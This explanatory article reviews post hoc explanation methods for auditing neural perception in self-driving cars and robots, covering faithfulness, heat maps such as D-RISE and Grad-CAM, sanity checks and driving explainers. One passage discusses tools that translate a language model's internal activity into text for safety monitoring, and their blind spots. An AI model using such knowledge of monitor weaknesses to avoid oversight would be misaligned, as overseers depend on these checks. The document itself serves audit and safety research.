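# Using post hoc explanations to audit AI perception in cars and robots

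## Perception systems, explanations and audits

Self-driving cars and mobile robots use neural networks to find the people, vehicles and obstacles around them. Engineers can measure how often such a network is right, but it consists of millions of learned numbers, and reading them does not reveal why it reported a pedestrian in one image and missed one in the next. A post hoc explanation is an attempt to supply the reason afterwards. The explainer, a separate method or model, is applied to a working network and produces a heat map or a sentence about something the network did. Safety auditors can then look for faults that accuracy figures don't show, such as a detector recognising pedestrians mostly by the zebra crossing next to them. However, an explanation can seem right and still be wrong about the network.

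### One camera frame in a modular system

Developers traditionally build self-driving software as a chain of separate modules. *Architecture 1.0*, the design of the open-source driving project Autoware, is a typical chain of sensing, perception, planning and control. Suppose a camera on a car running Autoware captures a frame of a person about to step off the kerb. The sensing stage applies only simple preprocessing to the raw data, then passes the frame to the perception system, which turns sensor data into a description of the scene. The perception system also receives lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses), radar data, the car's position and a map.

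A detector, usually a neural network, draws a box around each object it finds in the frame and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Autoware's modules pass these on in *ObjectClassification*, a fixed format from ROS (the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots). In this format, 7 stands for a pedestrian and the score is a probability from 0.0 to 1.0, so the person at the kerb might be recorded as a 7 with a probability of 0.91. A tracker then estimates the person's speed and gives them an identity that carries over from frame to frame, and a prediction module estimates where they will walk. Autoware's *Perception component design* also uses the tracking results to keep an object on the list when the detector loses it for a moment.

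The planner receives the finished object list and never sees the image. From the list, the traffic lights and the map it works out a trajectory, the path of the car over the next few seconds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write a trajectory as

$$a_t = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{\Phi}$$

where $(x_i, y_i)$ is the position the car should reach at step $i$ and $\Phi$ is the number of steps ahead. A controller converts the positions into commands. In Apollo, another open-source driving platform, these are throttle, brake and steering.

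The detector can make three kinds of error here. It can miss the person, perhaps because the score fell below the threshold for keeping the box. No box then reaches the list, and the planner has no pedestrian to brake for. It can mistake a shadow or a figure on a poster for a pedestrian, and the car may brake unnecessarily. Or it can find the person but misclassify them. Labelling a pedestrian as a bicycle would make the prediction of their path less reliable. The ROS format also has a class for things a car can safely drive over, such as a leaf, and putting a pedestrian in that class would be far worse.

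A detector failure does not always make the car fail. Autoware has a separate module that picks out the lidar points of anything the car must avoid, whatever its class, so a car may stop for a person its detector missed. A correct explanation of the detector's bounding box can therefore be a wrong explanation of the car's movement, and vice versa.

### Systems that merge the steps

An object list helps anyone who checks the car because it is a readable record of what lay between the sensor data and the action. Engineers who know what was in a scene can compare it with the perception module's output and test that module by itself. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, makes this point about Waymo's cars. But Hu and colleagues note that perception errors grow as they pass from module to module, and that hand-made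 interfaces between the modules work poorly in unusual scenes.

End-to-end models avoid those interfaces by learning the whole mapping from sensor data to trajectory. In the purest form, which Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* calls learned driving, a single network has no separate part for detecting traffic lights or lanes, and whatever it has learned about them is in its internal features. It also produces no list of detected objects that someone could check to see whether it registered a person at the kerb. Autoware counts the lack of an explicit scene description among the approach's main open problems, because without one engineers find it hard to debug the network or establish what it has learned.

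Some end-to-end systems still produce an explicit list of objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such model, which the company trains as a whole. One component quickly fuses camera, lidar and radar data. Another, a vision-language model (VLM), takes images and text, produces text, and helps with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder combines their outputs into a trajectory, which a separate layer in the car checks. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) includes a diagram of the same model that shows rationales and text tokens.

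A vision-language-action (VLA) model produces both text and a trajectory from camera images. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which writes a short passage linking a driving decision to its causes, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb". According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the vision-language model (VLM) first reads the camera images, the car's recent motion and a prompt, and writes the passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A second network then starts from random noise and refines it into a trajectory. At every layer, this network reads the VLM's stored internal state, which by then represents the passage as well as the images. The passage is therefore part of the decision path, the chain of computations that determines what the machine does.

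The design is now small enough to run in a car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that the latest compact version turns pixels into a trajectory in 160 to 190 milliseconds and writes out its reasoning only when the situation requires it. NVIDIA (2026) has also applied Alpamayo to robot navigation.

A model can drive well without writing out its reasoning, though. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026) presents a camera-only model with 68 million parameters that was trained in under a day and scored better than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in simulation. This kind of driving policy outputs a path without a reason, so anyone who wants a reason has to add something that provides one.

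### Post hoc explanations

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, distinguish intrinsic explanations, which come from a model whose workings are readable, from post hoc ones, which look back at a model's decisions after training. For a box drawn around the person at the kerb, a post hoc explanation could be a saliency map, which colours the image by how much each region contributed to the box. It could also be a sentence from a language model, or a counterfactual test, in which someone changes one thing in the image and observes whether the output changes. The paper reproduces a counterfactual case in which a driving model switches from "stop" to "go" once researchers erase a pedestrian from the scene.

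Most post hoc explanations of perception models concern a single case, such as a frame in which the detector drew a box because of a pedestrian's legs. A safety check needs general statements about the model, such as "the detector relies on zebra crossings", because the car will meet frames that nobody has examined. Supporting a general statement takes many cases and a way to test the generalisation. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) describes GIFT, a method that collects counterfactuals for single cases, uses a language model to propose general patterns in them, and then edits images to test whether each pattern changes the output.

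### True of the scene, false about the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Researchers still use this distinction. The paper is about language software, but one of its examples applies directly to cars. In that example, a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations to put a model's decisions into words. The generator learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training ties its sentences to the model, so in the paper's words "there is no faithfulness guarantee".

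Suppose an explainer of this sort generates the following explanation for the box at the kerb: "This is a pedestrian because two legs and an upright body are visible." An engineer paints out the legs, and the score drops only from 0.91 to 0.89. She then restores the legs and paints out the zebra crossing in front of the person, and the score drops to 0.35. The detector was relying on the crossing, so the explanation describes the person accurately but gives the wrong reason for the detection. This matters because the same detector may well miss a person who crosses where there are no stripes.

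An explanation is grounded if the sensor data support what it says about the scene, which is separate from whether it is faithful to the system. The sentence about the legs is grounded but unfaithful. If a detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and the car brakes, "the car braked for a pedestrian" is ungrounded but a fair account of the system, whose object list did contain a pedestrian. That explanation is useful to anyone looking for perception faults, even though it sounds odd to a person watching the video.

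People who rate explanations will tend to give that one a low score. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against answers that people supply, since an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They add that explanations can help users do better work without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

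Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is unattainable. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input, and a critic who looks for such an input will find it. They propose assessing degrees of faithfulness instead, and an explanation might be sufficiently faithful only for some tasks or kinds of input. For example, heat maps for a pedestrian detector could be good enough to use in daylight at short range but useless at night.

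Measuring the degree brings its own difficulty. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures translate easily to images. Let $s(x)$ be the detector's score for the whole image and $R$ the region that the explanation credits. Sufficiency is

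$$s(x) - s(x^{R}),$$

where $x^{R}$ keeps only that region, and a low value counts as faithful. Comprehensiveness is

$$s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}),$$

where $x^{\setminus R}$ is the image without the region, and here a high value counts as faithful.

A detector may be able to recognise a person either from the legs or from the head and shoulders. An explanation that credits only the legs then does well on sufficiency, because the detector's score stays high when only the legs are visible, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the head and shoulders keep the score high when the legs are removed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness does not settle which measure to use, and that whoever runs the evaluation has to justify the choice by how they intend to use the explanation.

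### Who audits, and what they want to know

An audit is a structured check of a system against stated requirements. Auditors can report a problem or block a release, but they do not operate the system. Researchers also use the word for narrower checks. For example, *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) describes a protocol called Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing, which checks whether explanations of one fixed pedestrian detector stay equally faithful when the footage comes from a different dataset.

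A developer's own safety team usually has the best access, including to the network and its training data, and it wants explanations that lead to a repair. If zebra crossings inflate the score, the team can add training images of people crossing elsewhere. An outside assessor often sees less and has to decide whether the developer's evidence supports its claims. A convincing but false explanation is especially dangerous for an assessor, who takes it for the model's own reason and acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe much the same danger for a judge who reads a software prediction of reoffending together with a plausible but unfaithful reason for it.

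Regulators decide about fleets, so a statement about the whole model is more useful to them than any number of well-explained frames. An accident investigator needs to know what happened in a few seconds of one drive, and whether the detector missed the person or the planner received the person's bounding box and failed to act on it. Atakishiyev and colleagues regard investigation after a crash as a natural use for post hoc explanations. They add that an engineer may want far more technical detail than a passenger, who may be content with a plain sentence. An explainer that works from the detector's boxes is difficult to use when the detector missed a pedestrian, because there is no box to explain.

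Engineers have practical reasons to keep the explainer out of the decision path. A separate explainer leaves the model's output unchanged, which Atakishiyev and colleagues count as an advantage of post hoc methods, whereas Zablocki warns that a model trained to drive and explain jointly may drive less accurately. Large VLMs can also be slow, with response times that are hard to predict, and Understanding AI adds that they sometimes miss objects or report ones that are not there. Such an error could cause a wrong manoeuvre if the VLM were in the decision path, but only a wrong report if it comments on recordings. Keeping the explainer separate lets the developer replace it without changing driving software that has already been safety-tested. The drawback is that a false explanation has no effect on how the car drives, so the driving cannot reveal it.

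## How an explainer is attached without affecting the decision

An explainer is outside the decision path if the system that acts never receives anything the explainer produces. Let $f$ be that system, which could be a pedestrian detector or a complete driving model. Let $x$ be the sensor data and $h$ the internal state that $f$ computes on the way to its output $y$. Then

$$y = f(x), \qquad e = E(x, h, y),$$

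where $E$ is the explainer and $e$ the explanation. $E$ may use anything that went into $f$ or came out of it, but $e$ is never an input to $f$. Engineers can test this by replaying a recorded drive with the explainer switched on, and again with its sentences replaced by random words. The trajectories should be identical. Shared hardware is a possible complication, since an explainer running on the car's own processor could slow $f$ down without sending it anything.

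The equations describe a finished system. During training, developers adjust the weights of $f$, written $\theta$, to reduce a measure of error called a loss, and a loss that scores the explanations may change $\theta$ too. Keeping the explainer out of training as well requires

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{explain}} = 0,$$

which means that mistakes in the explanations never alter the weights of $f$. Developers can achieve this by freezing $\theta$ before they train $E$. They can also use a stop-gradient operation, which passes the values in $h$ to the explainer and blocks the corrections that would otherwise flow back.

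Many driving models that produce language do not meet these conditions. Alpamayo's text feeds into its trajectory, and a concept-wrapper network is designed so that its decision depends on human-readable concepts. *BLUE* (2026) presents a model that predicts, frame by frame, whether writing text will improve its driving, and writes only when it predicts an improvement. The design in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) is a mixed case. One output head produces throttle and steering and another produces text, but they share an underlying network, so training the text head can change the features used for steering unless the developer prevents it.

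### Outside narrators and side branches

An outside narrator receives only the input and the output, so $e = E(x, y)$. It can describe the scene and the action, and give the usual reason for such an action in such a scene. It also works when the assessor is not allowed to see the system's weights. But suppose two detectors report the person at the kerb with the same score, one because of the legs and the other because of the zebra crossing. The narrator receives identical information in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different explanations, and any single reason it gives will be wrong for at least one detector. Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues (2020), in *Driving Behavior Explanation with Multi-level Fusion*, similarly point out that a car may brake for a red light, a pedestrian or a stop sign, and that the braking alone does not reveal which.

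A language model that explains a system's output has more evidence to draw on if someone reruns the system on altered inputs. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024), in *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, removed one type of object at a time from a street image and recorded how a scene classifier's output changed. They put the results in a table and had a language model answer questions from it. Removing the cars lowered the classifier's probability for "parking lot" from 52% to 17%, so the language model had evidence for naming the cars as the main reason.

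The importance scores in such a table still need careful reading. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze gave 0 to the removal that produced the highest probability and 10 to the one that produced the lowest, and scaled the rest in between. The fence therefore scored 4, even though removing it didn't change the probability. Removing the driveways raised the probability to 76%, the second-largest change in the table, but they scored 0. A language model that repeated these scores accurately would mislead its user.

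A side branch also reads $h$, so it could in principle tell the two pedestrian detectors apart. But a network can hold information that has little effect on what it does. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, asked robots for a different object from the one usually requested in a familiar scene, such as the barbecue sauce instead of the tomato sauce. In simulation, robots controlled by four models still reached for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Yet in the two models they probed, a simple classifier trained on the internal state identified the requested object almost perfectly. A side branch that relied on this information could report that the robot was reaching for the barbecue sauce when the robot was picking up the tomato sauce.

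A counterfactual test on the internal state can show whether a network uses a piece of information. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built this check into MIND, a side branch for robot arms. MIND splits the internal state into many features, few of which are active at once, and names a feature only if a known fact, such as "the gripper closes next", is true almost every time the feature is active. In separate test runs, the researchers forced features to high values. In OpenVLA, a robot VLA model, the arm moved as the name predicted for 12 of 14 motion features. In another model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the arm moved along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Forcing the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of such steps from 36% to 6%, even though the name was a good guide to when the feature was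 active.

### Two early driving explainers

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built an early side branch for driving. Their controller divides dashcam images into a 12 by 20 grid and gives each region $i$ at time $t$ an attention weight $\alpha^c_{t,i}$, with the weights adding up to one. The weighted sum of the regions' features goes to the layers that predict acceleration and change of course. Kim and colleagues trained the controller, froze it, and then trained a text generator that receives the controller's outputs and writes what the car is doing and why.

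They compared three versions of the generator. Under strong alignment, it works from the image regions exactly as the controller weighted them. Under weak alignment, it learns its own attention weights $\alpha^j_{t,i}$ and incurs a penalty for departing from the controller's:

$$L_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\left(\log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i}\right),$$

where $\lambda_a$ sets the size of the penalty. Kim and colleagues call the output of both versions introspective explanations, because it draws on the controller's internal state. The remaining version has its own attention weights and no penalty, and they call its output rationalisation. In one clip the controller attended to a vehicle ahead. The aligned generators gave explanations such as the car in front moving slowly, whereas the rationalising one wrote that the car was turning right.

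Human judges accepted the three versions at similar rates. For 250 clips, a majority of three judges accepted 66.0% of the explanations under weak alignment, 62.4% of those under strong alignment and 64.0% of the rationalisations. The judges rated plausibility, so the result does not show which version was most faithful. The training sentences had a similar limitation, because they came from annotators who watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences are themselves rationalisations.

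Alignment also doesn't guarantee that an explanation cites what influenced the decision, because a controller can attend to a region that has no effect on its output. Kim and colleagues left the filtering of such regions to future work. Freezing the controller didn't make its driving fully independent of the explanations either, because before the freeze they had pushed it towards concentrated attention, which tended to produce better explanations. At the setting they used for the human ratings, the average error in acceleration was 2.68 m/s², compared with 2.29 m/s² when they did not push for concentrated attention.

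*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze, 2023) tested the design on London footage in which drivers explained their actions aloud as they drove. These labels are closer to a driver's real reasons than an observer's guesses are. The model's explanations scored 41.11 on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text, compared with 0.33 on the earlier dataset. However, the London sentences used a vocabulary of only 34 words, and none of the model's explanations was perfect. In any case, an auditor wants the network's reasons, which a driver's commentary does not record.

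Ben-Younes and colleagues' explainer, called BEEF, combines the driving network's decision with what the network registered in the scene. It takes the planned positions as a list of numbers $m$ and the features of a middle layer as another list $v$. For each possible cause $i$, such as "stop for a red light", it computes a score

$$\hat{c}_i = m^{\top} T_i\, v,$$

where $T_i$ is a table of learned weights. Because the formula multiplies entries of $m$ by entries of $v$, a braking trajectory can point to one cause when the features indicate a red light and to another when they indicate a pedestrian. The third of the network's five blocks worked best. Earlier blocks contained too little about objects, and later ones mostly repeated the decision. On 104 hours of Honda driving data, BEEF identified causes with a mean average precision of 50.96, compared with 48.39 for a version that did not use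 the trajectory.

BEEF's training labels are also human justifications. Ben-Younes and colleagues assume that a network trained to imitate a driver acts for the driver's reasons. An auditor is looking for cases where that assumption fails, but in those cases BEEF would still tend to output the reason a human would give.

The automatic scores from this period are also weak evidence. Ben-Younes and colleagues included a baseline that always outputs "because the light is red". It scored 59.5 on CIDEr-D, another measure of overlap with reference sentences, while Kim and colleagues' rationalising version had scored 62.0 and their best aligned version 69.5. BEEF was clearly better at matching human sentences, scoring 97.3.

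### RT-VLA: explanations from logged frames

*RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving model that keeps language out of real-time control. The model is distilled from SimLingo, a larger driving VLA, which means it was trained to reproduce SimLingo's outputs and internal features. An image encoder processes the front-camera picture. A driving branch combines the encoder's features with the car's speed and GPS targets to predict the path and speed. A separate language branch compresses the same features and writes comments from them.

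Huang and colleagues first trained the driving branch and froze it. They then trained the language branch on reference comments and the teacher's word probabilities, and refined it by having the teacher score text the student had written. During a drive, only the driving branch runs, and the system logs the camera frames. After a failure, engineers can pass the preceding frames to the language branch and read its comments.

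The model takes 34.48 milliseconds a frame to drive on a data-centre GPU, and 196 to drive and produce language. A car at 50 km/h covers about half a metre in 34 milliseconds and 2.7 metres in 196, so moving the language offline matters. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes scored on route completion with penalties for infractions, the model scored 85.19 with or without language, and SimLingo scored 85.07. Because the driving branch is frozen, retraining the commentary does not affect the driving.

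The evidence for the comments themselves is weaker. A language model scored them against reference texts for correctness, relevance and explanatory quality, and RT-VLA received 50.9 and SimLingo 51.8. Huang and colleagues did not test faithfulness, for example by erasing objects that the comments mentioned.

In their own comparison, a student trained without distillation drove very badly, scoring 34.05, but its commentary still scored 44.6. Distillation raised the driving score to 85.17 and the commentary score only to 47.0. Since the comments scored nearly as well when the network could barely drive, they probably depend much more on what is visible in the scene than on how the network chose its path.

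In one of the three failures that Huang and colleagues show, the comments indicate that the car stopped at a red light and later went ahead with its turn after the light had turned red again. An engineer would find the comments useful as a summary of the recording, but they don't show whether the network missed the second red light or detected it and drove on, and the two faults need different repairs.

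An experiment on chatbot safety suggests a better check, which is to compare an explainer that receives the model's internal states with one that doesn't. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that classifies requests to chatbots, and the chatbots' replies, as harmful or harmless. A separate audit decoder receives the conversation and the filter's internal states, and writes an explanation only on request. A stop-gradient prevents the decoder's training from changing the filter. A language model judged 86.45% of the explanations acceptable for a medium-sized filter and 87.73% for a larger one, compared with 83.75% for a decoder that received only the conversation.

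The internal states therefore added three or four percentage points to an outside narrator's score. Liu and colleagues state that useful explanations do not establish causal faithfulness, and they give an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong decision. The equivalent control for RT-VLA would be a commentary model trained on the same images with no connection to the driving network. If that model also scored about 50, RT-VLA's score would not be evidence that its comments reflect the driving network.

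### Translating internal activity into text

Newer tools try to translate a network's internal state directly into words. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this is proving feasible for language models and that Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on it. His team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

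*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes one such tool, a language model that takes another model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses another, in which one model describes an internal state in English and a second tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training for reconstruction ties the text to the state more closely than training to imitate human sentences does. However, both models first train on summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of the preceding text, so the way they describe states comes partly from outside the network.

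*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a network may have registered a pedestrian even if the oracle doesn't mention one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading internal activity can outperform reading the conversation only where the activity contains information that the conversation lacks. For a car, the comparison would be between reading the network's activity and using a narrator that has the video.

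No one appears to have published an application of these text-generating tools to a driving model. The closest robot study, *Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026), uses a related method, a "lens" that shows which single words an internal state is about to produce. The robot model it tested, G0.5, generates a short written plan and then arm movements, using the same network for both. Editing what the lens reads switched the hand named in 88% of the plans that named one, but redirected none of 35 reaches. The words depended mainly on one type of layer and the movements on another. The study covers a single model, and no physical robot carried out the movements. It also tested whether edits change the arm's movements, not whether readings predict them. Still, translating a driving model's internal state to check it may cover only the part of the network that produces words.

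### How explanations still reach behaviour

An explanation that $f$ never receives can still change what the machine does later, most directly through joint training. Ben-Younes and colleagues trained BEEF to drive and explain together, so the explanation loss could adjust the driving network. Training on driving alone gave an error of 1.33. The error rose to between 1.37 and 1.43 with most of the other designs they tried for combining $m$ and $v$, and only BEEF's final design kept it at 1.33. Deleting the explainer after joint training would not undo its effect on the driving.

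A person in the car may also act on an explanation. A supervising driver who reads on a display that the car is slowing for a pedestrian may decide not to brake. If the system has missed the pedestrian, the message will have contributed to any collision that follows. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze avoid this problem by limiting their assistant to questions asked in non-critical situations.

Engineers act on explanations more slowly, but with wider effects. Huang and colleagues expect their explainer's comments to help identify failures and guide the development of safer models. Suppose a comment attributes a collision to a missed brake light, but the network detected the light and planned badly. The team might add thousands of brake-light images, retrain the network, and ship it to every car with the planning fault still in place. Freezing the driving branch doesn't prevent this, because the engineers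 unfreeze it to retrain it.

The last route is a run-time monitor, which may act within a fraction of a second. If software stops or corrects the machine on the basis of an explanation, the action becomes

$$y' = g(f(x), e),$$

where $g$ is the rule that combines the two, and the explainer is back in the decision path. MIND shows why it matters which part of an explainer the monitor uses. In simulation with $\pi_{0.5}$, its numerical alarm caught 99% of failures and went off in 3% of successful attempts. The written diagnosis, which a language model composes from the same features, named the right type of failure in only about a third of cases, and in 15 of 48 with OpenVLA. Stopping the arm when the alarm sounds would usually be justified, whereas choosing a correction from the diagnosis would usually mean fixing the wrong problem. Even the alarm needs testing on the machine that will use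 it: on a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues could not distinguish their main version from chance, partly because operators stopped failing attempts after about two seconds. Once a monitor of either kind can intervene, safety tests of $f$ alone no longer cover the machine's behaviour.

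## Heat maps for object detectors and tests of their faithfulness

Heat maps for object detectors are not trained on human-written reasons, so they avoid the main weakness of the driving explainers that learned to write like an annotator. They can still mislead, because a map that highlights a pedestrian's body looks right whether or not the body affected the detector's score. Auditors therefore need a way to test the map against the detector.

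### How D-RISE makes a map

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) explained image classifiers by hiding random parts of a picture many times and recording how the output changed. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to object detectors with a method called D-RISE. D-RISE needs only a detector's inputs and outputs, so an outside assessor can use it without access to the network's weights.

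*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, a 2026 audit by Ruben Florez-Zela, applies D-RISE to pedestrians. Suppose an auditor follows the same procedure for the person at the kerb. She crops the image around the detector's box, leaving a margin as large as the box itself on every side. She lays a grid of 8 by 8 cells over the crop and makes each cell visible or hidden at random, with equal probability. Enlarging the grid to the size of the crop gives a mask that hides about half of the picture. She then runs the detector on the masked crop and records how much of the original detection survives:

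$$f(x) = \max_{j\,:\,c_j = c_0} \; s_j \cdot \mathrm{IoU}(b_j, b_0).$$

Here $j$ numbers the detections in image $x$. Each detection has a box $b_j$, a class $c_j$ and a confidence score $s_j$, and the original detection has box $b_0$ and class $c_0$. IoU (intersection over union) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The response $f(x)$ is therefore high only if the detector still finds a person in the same place with high confidence, and it is zero if the detector finds no person.

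After $N$ masks, she adds the masks together, weighting each by its response:

$$S(u) = \frac{r_1 M_1(u) + r_2 M_2(u) + \dots + r_N M_N(u)}{pN},$$

where $S(u)$ is the map's value at pixel $u$, $r_i$ is the response to the crop under mask $i$, $M_i(u)$ is that mask's value at the pixel (from 0 for hidden to 1 for visible), and $p$ is the probability that a cell is visible. A pixel's value in the map $S$ is roughly the average response over the masks that left it visible.

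Three masks are enough to show the arithmetic. With the zebra crossing hidden, the detector returns a box with an overlap of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.40, so the response is 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. With the legs hidden, the response is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, and with a patch of wall hidden it is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86. The crossing is visible in the last two cases, so its score is their average, 0.77. The same calculation gives 0.61 for the legs and 0.52 for the wall. The map is hottest on the crossing, which is correct for this detector.

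Real masks hide many parts of the image at once, so separating the effects of each part takes many masks. Florez-Zela used 2,000 per detection and repeated this with five random seeds. Petsiuk and Jain's team mostly used 5,000 per image, which took about 70 seconds with one detector and 170 with another on a data-centre GPU. The mask grid limits the map's detail. In Florez-Zela's crops, one cell is about three-eighths as tall as the pedestrian, so a map can distinguish the legs from the head but can barely distinguish a foot from a shin.

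The best evidence for D-RISE comes from a test where the researchers knew what the detector had learned. Petsiuk and colleagues added a coloured dot at a corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box in a set of training images, and did the same for stop signs. They trained a detector on these images, then moved the dot around in new ones. A dot on empty background could make the detector detect a hydrant, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. In another image, the detector misclassified a hydrant as a bottle, and the map highlighted the hydrant's bottle-shaped top instead. These are only a few examples, but a pedestrian detector that relied on zebra crossings would have a similar fault.

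### Maps made from activations

Grad-CAM and EigenCAM are much faster than D-RISE, but they need access to the network's internal values. A convolutional layer in a detector produces a stack of channels. Each channel $A^k$ is a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image the network found some learned feature. Grad-CAM combines the channels according to how strongly each one influences a chosen score $s$:

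$$G_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The derivative measures how much the score would change if the value at one position changed slightly, and $w_k$ is its average over the channel.

Grad-CAM works for a classifier, which gives one score per class for the whole image. A detector produces many boxes, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that Grad-CAM could not isolate individual detections in YOLOv3, a widely used detector. In YOLOv3, its calculation amounts to selecting a single channel that serves many detections, so the map highlights every object of a similar category. An auditor who asked about the person at the kerb would get a map that also highlighted other people on the pavement. Grad-CAM also explains only the class score, whereas D-RISE accounts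 for the box's location too.

EigenCAM computes a heat map from the activations of one layer, without using a score. It finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation in those activations (the first principal component) and shows how strongly each location matches it. This takes one run of the network and involves no randomness. But the calculation doesn't use the class or the box, so two pedestrians in the same picture get the same map. The map can show what stands out in the layer, but not why the detector drew a particular box.

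### Randomisation checks

A map cannot explain a network if it would look the same for a different network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They had noticed that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a trained network. In the first test, they replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

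Grad-CAM and plain gradients (how much the score changes with each pixel) passed the test, in which the network's weights are replaced with random ones. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, hardly changed. Neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Such problems were hard to spot by looking at the maps. With Integrated Gradients, another popular method, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

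Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned these failures. They pointed out that when a picture has one centred object, a map has little else to highlight, even if the network is untrained. They made pictures that paired, for example, an espresso with a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the test.

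Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a more serious problem with the test. Maps score better the more they change, so a map of pure noise gets an excellent score. They also showed that a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, the lake remains irrelevant however the layers above are randomised. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test but much better when they covered image regions and measured the effect on the output.

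Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs to the original test. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before the comparison, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. In their tests, this narrowed the largest gap between methods by only about a tenth. The second measures how much more disordered a map becomes once all the weights are random. None of the methods they tested consistently scored best under either repair. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists the original test as a measure of fidelity, but passing it is best treated as a minimum requirement.

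Whether an explanation method passes a sanity check also depends on the detector. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four gradient-based methods to three detectors and scored by eye how much the maps changed. All four methods scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with SSD, but with Faster R-CNN two scored 5 and two scored only 1. The scores are based on 15 detections, but an auditor still should not assume that a method that passed on one detector will pass on the next.

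D-RISE also passes. Petsiuk and colleagues report that its maps become unintelligible when the detector's weights are random, as expected, because the maps are computed from the detector's own responses. This result rules out the edge-detector problem, but it doesn't show that the hottest region mattered most.

### The deletion test

The deletion test checks this more directly. An auditor removes pixels from the image in the order of importance that the map gives them, usually by painting them black or grey, and runs the detector after each step. If the map is right, the response should collapse early. The score is the area under the response curve,

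$$A = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T f(x_t)\,dt,$$

where $x_t$ is the image without the top-ranked fraction $t$ of its pixels and $T$ is the largest fraction removed. A smaller area counts as more faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the test with RISE, along with an insertion test that starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. They wanted measures that did not depend on human judgement. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a map that highlights the road is correct, but a comparison with human-drawn outlines would mark it wrong.

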